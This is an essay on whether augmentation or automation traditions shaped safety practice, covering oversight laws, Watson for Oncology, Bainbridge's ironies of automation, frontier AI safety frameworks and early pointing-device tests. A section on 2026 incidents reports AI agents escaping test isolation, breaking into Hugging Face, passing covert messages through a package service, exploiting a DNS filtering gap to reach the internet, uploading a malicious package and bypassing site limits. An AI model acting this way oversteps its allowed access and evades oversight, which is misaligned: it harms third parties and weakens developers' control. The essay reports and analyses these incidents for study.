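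The power plant, the airliner and the test car all belong to the automation tradition. The promise of a human in the loop links them to assistive products, and Elish considers that promise common rhetoric in interface design. Tesla made it in 2015, when Elon Musk said that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, but that they had to keep them there and remained responsible. California regulators later brought a case over Tesla's marketing of driver assistance.

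Overseers can have little influence even when nobody is looking for someone to blame. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work tolerable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The team used the feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first. New interface features made the work more stimulating and sociable, but the tutors remained unsure whether they had any effect. The sample was small and the stakes were low, but a hospital or a bank could easily set up the same arrangement, naming an overseer whose objections have no way of changing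 the machine's behaviour.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Governments often require human oversight of algorithms by law as a safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-scoring tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

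Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each one. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and he concludes from research on automation bias and on judges' use of risk scores that they mostly cannot. Policies that call for meaningful oversight do not define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, weigh all the relevant information and be free to disagree. He finds that these measures either fail to improve decisions or are extremely hard to achieve.

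His second argument is that oversight rules make a doubtful algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences, in which case its accuracy matters a great deal.

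Agencies can also praise a tool while playing down its role. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had put the system's error rate at 96 per cent.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the person using the tool to the institution that buys it. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm should be part of the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, he would give the algorithm a smaller role the more individual judgement the decision required and the less trustworthy the algorithm was. If people were to work with the algorithm, developers would test the combination in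 the laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners. The agency could adopt it only if decisions improved and reviewers could do the job assigned to them, and it would keep monitoring both after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the City Council's consent before using surveillance technology.

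The finding most relevant to safety practice is that no existing policy he knew of required testing the person and the algorithm together before use, even though the policies relied on that combination for protection. Engelbart's unit of analysis was the same combination.

His case has weak points. He found documents by searching for recent legislation and chose the risk-scoring tools because they were controversial, so the proportions are weak evidence about policies in general. He read the policies but did not follow agencies to see whether oversight rules made them less careful. He acknowledges one evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In doubtful cases, he would leave the decision to people alone without requiring the proof he demands for people working with an algorithm, even though he cites evidence that algorithms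 can predict more accurately and fairly than public servants.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM is the best-known commercial case. In 2016 it told the White House science office that it was guided by the term "augmented intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" because its systems were meant to enhance human expertise. This assistive language came after Watson had become famous in 2011 for beating two human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

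IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. A doctor entered a patient's details, and the software sorted possible treatments into those it recommended, those to consider and those to avoid, with links to supporting literature. The doctor made the final choice. In 2018 Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from the summer of 2017 about how the software was trained. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had written "synthetic" cases about invented patients and supplied the treatments they would choose. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and the advice for each cancer reflected the preferences of only a few specialists.

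The presentations described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, the software suggested that a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding receive chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that carried a prominent warning about serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed this example came from testing and did not involve a real patient. STAT found no report that the software had harmed anyone.

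An earlier STAT investigation, in 2017, found that IBM was selling the product without having run clinical trials of its effectiveness or opened it to critical review by outside scientists. Most of the published studies measured concordance, meaning how often the software agreed with doctors. At Manipal Hospitals in India, it agreed with a panel of cancer specialists in 93 per cent of 638 breast cancer cases. Concordance is a weak test of an advisory product because a tool that always agrees with the specialists adds nothing to their decisions, and when it disagrees, the figure does not show who was right. To learn whether Watson augmented doctors' judgment, IBM would have had to compare their decisions, and preferably their patients' outcomes, with and without it.

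IBM replied that it had improved the software using customer feedback, new scientific evidence and new treatments. It said that 11 software releases in the previous year had added national guidelines for several cancers, and that 230 hospitals were using the product. Regular updates are a form of maintenance, and they may have removed some of the bad advice. But when a company relies on customer feedback, customers find the faults after the sale, while they are treating patients.

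The case supports the sceptics' claim about scrutiny better than their claim about blame. IBM said its software augmented doctors but had little evidence of how well doctors performed with it. However, no prominent example emerged of a doctor taking the blame for the software's advice. Doctors also noticed that some recommendations were poor, and one at a Florida hospital told IBM that the product was useless for most cases, so leaving the final decision to doctors may have prevented harm. One product also cannot show that the label caused the thin testing. IBM was in a hurry to sell, and since 2016 US law has exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device.

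The same label also covers a product with much better evidence. In *This ophthalmologist is doing health care AI the right way*, an American Medical Association article, Robeznieks uses "augmented intelligence" for IDx-DR, which checks diabetic patients for eye disease in primary care offices. It returns a result without waiting for an eye specialist, and an abnormal result can lead to an automatic appointment. It takes over more of the specialist's work than Watson for Oncology did, yet its maker tested it on 900 patients at ten sites. Deloitte has also counted route planning with Waze and translation with Google Translate as augmentation, because a person sets the goal and evaluates the options. A buyer can learn very little from a term this broad about how carefully anyone tested a product.

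### European law on advice and decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats decisions made with a machine's help differently from decisions made by a machine alone. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Even these decisions require safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

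The word "solely" in Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which Green quotes, warned early on that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubberstamped" it. The article is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another formally makes the decision.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on such a chain in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score. It told her the score and broadly how it worked, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly"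 on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. Their ruling makes the "assistive" label much less useful, because the legal category now depends on what the recipient does with the score. But it leaves open how much reliance counts as strong, and a borrower will rarely know how a bank combines a score with other information. The ruling also does not require anyone to measure whether bank staff can recognise a bad score.

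The EU AI Act of 2024 makes a similar distinction in advance. It lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and access to essential services, in which AI systems normally count as high-risk and carry extra duties. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also do one of four limited jobs:

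- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- carry out a preparatory task, such as translating documents before someone assesses them

A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption. Software that scores job applicants on their personal characteristics is therefore high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final choice, and its vendor can't avoid that classification by describing the score as preparation. This limit prevents much of what the sceptics fear. For other systems, the provider first judges whether its own product qualifies. It has to document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU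 database. Authorities can reclassify the product and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Under the Act, human involvement can therefore help to take a system out of the high-risk category, but it is mandatory for the systems that remain there. Article 14 requires much more than nominal oversight, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. For most of the listed uses, providers also assess their own compliance.

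These duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and no longer requiring providers to register systems they consider exempt. The Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to delay the duties for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, but kept the registration requirement. They also kept Article 6(3), including its ban on exempting systems that profile people. Because of the delay, there is no enforcement record yet to show whether providers use the exemption honestly.

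### New York City's hiring law

New York City has a longer record. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, prohibits employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the employer has given the required notices. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out these duties in guidance and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. The audit must compare how the tool treats candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must publish a summary. The law does not cap the disparities a tool may show.

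The law covers software that "substantially assists" a decision as well as software that replaces one, so its text gives no protection to tools labeled assistive. But the city's rules define substantial assistance narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers can buy the same software and have different legal duties because they describe their hiring process differently.

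The weighting test is also a poor measure of influence. Suppose an employer gives a software score 30 per cent of the weight and two interviewers' ratings 35 per cent each. If the interviewers rate everyone either 7 or 8 out of 10 while software scores run from 2 to 9, the interviews can separate two candidates by at most 0.7 points and the software by up to 2.1. The software will largely determine the ranking, even though it counts as a minor factor under the test because its weight is not the largest.

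*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on compliance in the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched employers' websites as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Among the 267 with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

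The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot identify the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out". The law did change some behaviour, since one company reported using these tools elsewhere but avoiding them for jobs in New York.

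Only nine of the 386 measurements in the published audits fell below 0.8, meaning that one group's selection or scoring rate was less than four-fifths of the most favoured group's. US employment practice commonly treats such a gap as a warning sign of discrimination. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that line, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. *Null Compliance* cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but its figures are what one would expect if they did.

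The New York State Comptroller later audited enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the city's system ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that all 32 companies had published an audit. The city was therefore checking employers that admitted the law applied to them, so its review could not find any that had wrongly opted out.

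The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the state audit found the law allowed proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. The department has since gained money and staff under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools.

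### When a lighter rule for advice is justified

A good reply to the sceptics is that a person who really decides can use information the software lacks, reject a bad suggestion and answer for the result. Reference books, calculators and search engines all influence decisions, and few people would want a regulator to approve each one. If the law treated a translation tool as strictly as a program that rejects loan applications, it would burden useful products and give makers no reason to leave decisions to people. Lighter regulation is sensible when the person has the competence, time, information and authority to reach a different answer. This is a fuller version of Grudin's condition for treating a computer as a harmless tool.

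The laws differ in how far they check that condition.

| Rule | When a system counts as mere help | Who judges first | What anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The recipient does not draw strongly on its output | The organisations involved | Courts and regulators can examine actual reliance, usually after a complaint |
| AI Act Article 6(3) | It does a limited job, does not materially influence the decision and does not profile people | The provider | Authorities can review the provider's reasoning |
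| Local Law 144 | Its score is not the only, heaviest or overriding factor | The employer | The city can investigate, while the required audit measures the tool's bias |

SCHUFA comes closest to a real test, because the court looked at what banks did when they received a low score. The AI Act's exemption depends mostly on how a provider predicts its system will be used, and New York's on how an employer describes its own procedure. None of the three requires anyone to test whether the person in charge can recognise a wrong answer.

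Counting how often people overrule the software would not be enough, because a reviewer can look independent while adding errors. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer overrules 60. If only ten of those 60 were wrong, the reviewer has missed 40 errors and replaced 50 correct answers with incorrect ones, raising the total number of errors from 50 to 90. A regulator would need to know which recommendations were wrong, and could find out by, for example, planting cases with known answers among the real ones. An employer or bank could run the same check before any law requires it.

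## The case that hazard and liability shape safety practice, whatever the research tradition

Whether an employer or a bank checks its reviewers with planted cases probably depends on what a mistake would cost it. A third view is that safety practice in general works the same way. On this view, makers test and supervise a system according to how much harm it can do and how much of the cost they would bear, and it makes little difference whether they set out to help people or to replace them.

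The economics of accidents gives the idea a simple form. Let H be the damage an accident would do, p₀ its probability without a precaution, p₁ its probability with the precaution, and s the share of the damage the maker expects to bear through compensation, fines and lost sales. To a maker that cares only about money, the precaution is worth:

s × (p₀ − p₁) × H

Suppose a trial costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. It prevents $500,000 of expected damage, so a maker that would bear all the damage should run it. A maker that would bear only a quarter would save $125,000, less than the trial costs, and should skip it. The maker's research tradition doesn't affect this calculation. An assistive label can affect it if, as sceptics complain, the label shifts blame to the user, because that reduces the share of the damage the maker bears.

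A research tradition could still matter because the maker needs some idea of how likely the accident is and needs to know a precaution that works, and researchers in that tradition could discover both.

### A division that runs through both fields

Terry Winograd came to think that the division between AI and HCI was less fundamental than one found within both fields. In *Shifting viewpoints* (2006), he argued that researchers in each field differ in how they relate knowledge to design, and he called the two orientations rationalistic and design. According to *Terry Winograd's Shift from AI to HCI* (2011), a blog post on the paper, rationalistic researchers model people as cognitive machines, while design researchers study how people interact with their surroundings.

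HCI had rationalists. In 1983 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published a method for predicting how long a skilled user would take over a task, by adding up standard times for keystrokes, pointing and thinking. Grudin notes that AI researchers also claim Newell as a founder of their field. AI researchers sometimes studied users, too. In 1977 a group that included Winograd reported in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on a language-understanding experiment that identified usability problems.

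To make a system safe, a rationalistic team would presumably specify what it should do and verify that it does it, while a design team would have people use it and see what goes wrong. Either approach could prevent an accident, but specifications have a weakness that Winograd, in an earlier essay on thinking machines, called "gaps of anticipation," meaning that nobody can think of every situation in advance in any domain of realistic size.

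His argument makes the distinction between augmentation and automation seem less fundamental. But it replaces that distinction with another intellectual one, so the case that hazard shapes safety practice needs other evidence.

### What people learned from supervising machines

Some of that evidence comes from human factors, whose researchers worked out how people supervise machines in places where a mistake could kill someone. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgment. Machines were better at fast responses, repetitive work, calculation and doing many things at once. Designers turned these lists into a rule of thumb that each task should go to whichever did it better. In 1960 Licklider divided the work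 between people and computers in much the same way.

The ten-level scale that Shneiderman criticised came from Sheridan and Verplank's work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its middle levels distinguish arrangements that are often grouped together as "human in the loop". At level five, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level seven it acts first and then informs the person. If the person is busy or asleep, the action goes ahead at level six but not at level five.

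In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to the four functions of acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another. They advised designers to consider first how each level of automation affects the operator's workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They were wary of heavily automating the choice of action when the risk was high. Their advice depends on the hazard, and it applies equally to a program sold as decision support, which automates the analysis and leaves the last step to a person.

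### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why dividing up tasks by ability is not enough. She described a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The designer's own errors then become a major source of trouble, and the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These leftover tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them. Mostly, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

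Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots back and forth. After years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

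An operator also has to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

Watching the machine is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account, since a person cannot then check its decisions in real time.

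She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator. If people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. This is a condition for release that depends entirely on the hazard.

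Bainbridge thought the problem would remain even if the machine became an adviser. People who follow advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves. She cited a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

Safety practice could still be poor even where the hazard was present and known. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap computing power let developers bypass company procedures and build less dependable systems. Thirty-five years after Bainbridge's paper appeared, Uber put a safety driver in the position she had described.

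### Safety frameworks at companies that want autonomous AI

The leading companies trying to build AI that works by itself publish elaborate safety frameworks for their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. If careful practice came mainly from the augmentation tradition, these companies ought to have little of it.

The main ideas were in circulation by 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny of models and continued monitoring afterwards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific protections at each one, and be ready to pause if those protections were missing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares companies' policies and lists conditions for halting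 development among their shared features. The policies also share an intention to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, since a poor score might otherwise only mean that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or made too little effort.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do that would require stronger protection, whatever the product built on the model is called. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

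A safety case goes further by making a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks of a particular activity are acceptable. Safety cases are established in other dangerous industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

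OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current procedures, which divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment and require it to pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains how the protections change from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI does not rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) alone to prevent harm. It isolates and monitors the model, and repeatedly has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

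Internal deployment removes much of that isolation by giving the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a large change in risk. Before allowing this, staff test whether the model evades restrictions and replay records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before external release, OpenAI adds evaluations and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders. It also investigates misuse after release, partly because some patterns show up only across several accounts.

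Much of this resembles the supervision of an industrial plant, with barriers, alarms, an emergency stop and incident reports. Its description of procedure goes well beyond anything in the augmentation tradition's founding texts, but OpenAI wrote it after two serious failures.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, agents that should have had no contact with one another left messages in a service for managing software packages and used it to reach the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI,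 part II* says that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure the full cyber risk.

The test for danger had itself caused harm. This is a clear example of Bainbridge's "irony", which *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes to mean a solution that makes its problem worse.

OpenAI tightened its controls, but in September a different control failed. An agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found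 the Internet* (2026) reported that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but did not work. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the alarm fails, but in this case the shutdown failed after the alarm had worked.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held. This supports the use of safety cases, because investigators can check assumptions that are written down. The false assumption is also a gap of anticipation of the kind Winograd described.

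OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It blocked the route in two independent places and built a central "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to decide to give the order, which may be the larger part of any delay.

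Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, followed a similar course. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three escapes in which Claude models reached real systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic traced the escapes to badly configured network isolation at an outside testing partner. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. In October it reported that Claude had also submitted real web forms and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

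Two companies affected by the earlier escapes did not notice until Anthropic told them. A victim that does not know about an intrusion cannot sue, so without disclosure the developer's share of the cost, s, would have been close to zero. The liability part of the theory therefore works better where the law forces companies to report intrusions.

### Laws that go by size

Neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bases its duties on whether a product is assistive. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's revenue threshold is also $500 million, according to The Paypers in *New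 York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and its reporting deadline is 72 hours.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A company cannot avoid the statute by keeping a person in charge, since in the weapons case the danger comes from that person. New York City's hiring law gives employers much more room to avoid it that way.

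OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements, and the framework depends on legal thresholds for computing power. The company's older Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds, and it continues alongside the new one. OpenAI therefore had a safety policy before the law required one, so regulation cannot fully explain that policy. California's penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold.

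Size is also a crude measure of hazard. A smaller company could fine-tune a powerful model for a dangerous purpose and stay below both thresholds, while a large developer has to comply even if its model is harmless.

### Whether fear of autonomy produced the frameworks

One objection is that hazard may not be independent of the research aim. People who wanted to build autonomous machines also worried about them, and the frameworks may have grown out of that worry. If so, the automation tradition produced safety practices because of its aim.

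Fear of machine autonomy is certainly old, and it also appears throughout the modern documents. Grudin quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Five years later, the AI researcher Ross Quillian told *Life* magazine that people might have to choose sides between humanity and its machines. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that agents used inside a company could sabotage research or copy themselves out of its computers. OpenAI's reasons for strict controls during research include the huge number of actions its models take without a person looking at each one, and the scale of some experiments, such as the 10,000 agents it set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

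But the fear existed for more than half a century before developers began adopting thresholds and halting conditions in 2023, when models had become powerful enough to make the danger plausible. The frameworks also cover dangers that don't depend on autonomy. When OpenAI (2026) announced its governance framework in May, it listed cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation along with loss of control. Helping someone make a biological weapon is a danger of augmentation. Testers look for it with uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with the model than without it, the kind of gain Engelbart wanted to make large.

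Older examples also suggest that hazard shapes safety practice more than the research aim does. Maes's agents acted on their own, but they only negotiated over second-hand CDs, and nobody built a safety case for them. Shneiderman's patient-triggered morphine pump is assistive, but it needs dose limits because an overdose can kill. The research aim influences practice mostly by determining what a system can do and therefore what can go wrong.

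The timing is harder to explain on the third view. METR warned in January 2025 that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which drew on aviation and nuclear power, urged developers to do their risk management work before the final training run. OpenAI's largest changes came after July 2026. If the size of the hazard were enough to change practice, these warnings should have had more effect.

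Thresholds set in advance did play some part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons for concern. The company held back its largest planned training run at that point, before Astra's release. Yet eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting a safety rulebook it considered outdated, just as a model approached the top of the rulebook's scale.

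We can't easily tell how much of the change came from companies newly appreciating the danger and how much came from outside pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes lawmakers and technical experts pressing the companies to slow down in the same weeks. An accident raises both a company's estimate of the risk and the share of the damages it expects to pay, so the formula predicts more caution either way.

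The formula also leaves out competitors. A developer that pauses alone bears the cost and may lose ground to rivals that continue. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's suggested remedy, which would require all leading developers to show that their safeguards work before going beyond agreed limits. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the limit or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

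## Whether an assistive aim changed how systems are tested

If the aims of augmentation and automation shaped testing, we would expect augmentation researchers to have tested people using tools and AI researchers to have scored machines. The record fits this expectation fairly well for pointing devices and text editors, but less well for systems that give advice, where mistakes can do more damage.

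### The mouse and its rivals

In the mid-1960s, Engelbart's laboratory used a small NASA grant to find out how people could best point at text on a screen. *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation* (English, Engelbart and Berman, 1967) reports a comparison of a light pen, a joystick, a knee-operated lever, a pivoting arm called the Grafacon, and the laboratory's own new device, the mouse. According to *Graphic Display Interaction* (McCann, 1978), a review for Canada's defence department, users had to select the middle X in a group of Xs, and the researchers recorded how long it took and how often they missed. Eight of the users were experienced and three were novices.

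The time included moving a hand between the keyboard and the device, because people who edit text constantly switch between typing and pointing. Embley and Nagy (1981), in *Behavioral Aspects of Text Editors*, give the average times in seconds, before any penalty for errors:

| Device | Experienced users, one character | Experienced users, one word | Novices, one character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1.93 | 1.68 | 2.62 |
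| Light pen | 2.13 | 1.81 | 2.43 |
| Grafacon | 2.43 | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Joystick controlling position | 2.87 | 1.99 | 3.29 |
| Joystick controlling speed | not tested | not tested | 5.22 |
| Knee lever | not tested | not tested | 2.36 |

Both groups made the fewest errors with the mouse, but novices were faster with the knee lever and the light pen than with the mouse. Engelbart later recalled, however, on the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* page, that the mouse "won in every category".

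By later standards the experiment was weak. It included only three novices, and the researchers reported no statistical measures, so readers can't tell which differences were due to chance. The joystick moved the cursor twice as far as the mouse did for the same hand movement, which may have made it harder to aim. The light pen had a clumsy mounting. English and colleagues knew about such faults, and McCann notes that they warned against applying their results to whole classes of device.

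They also concluded that the choice of device depended on what else the hand had to do and how easily it could reach the device and take control of it, more than on differences in speed and accuracy. Engelbart (1973) wrote that the time needed to switch between pointing and typing had proved surprisingly important. The light pen was tiring to hold up, and users had to keep picking it up and putting it down, while the mouse stayed where they left it. These findings concern a person, a tool and a job together, which is what Engelbart's 1962 framework had proposed to study.

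But the method was older than the augmentation programme, and human factors specialists had been using it for a decade before the mouse existed. In 1953 two researchers compared a joystick-like control with a pencil control for picking out targets on a simulated radar screen, and a year later another compared a joystick with a trackball.

Riskier uses were not always tested better. McCann describes a survey of twelve pointing devices for possible use in air traffic control. It reported no comparative trials of its own and relied heavily on opinions, such as whether a device was "natural" to use. Although the survey was only preliminary, people choosing a device for text editing had better evidence than people considering one for air traffic control.

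Engelbart's group did not run anything like the pointing experiment on most of what it built. *Study for the Development of Human Intellect Augmentation Techniques* (Engelbart, English and Rulifson, 1967), a progress report to NASA, explained that the group's members served as their own experimental subjects. They judged each new feature by how much it improved their own work. Engelbart had planned this bootstrapping in 1962.

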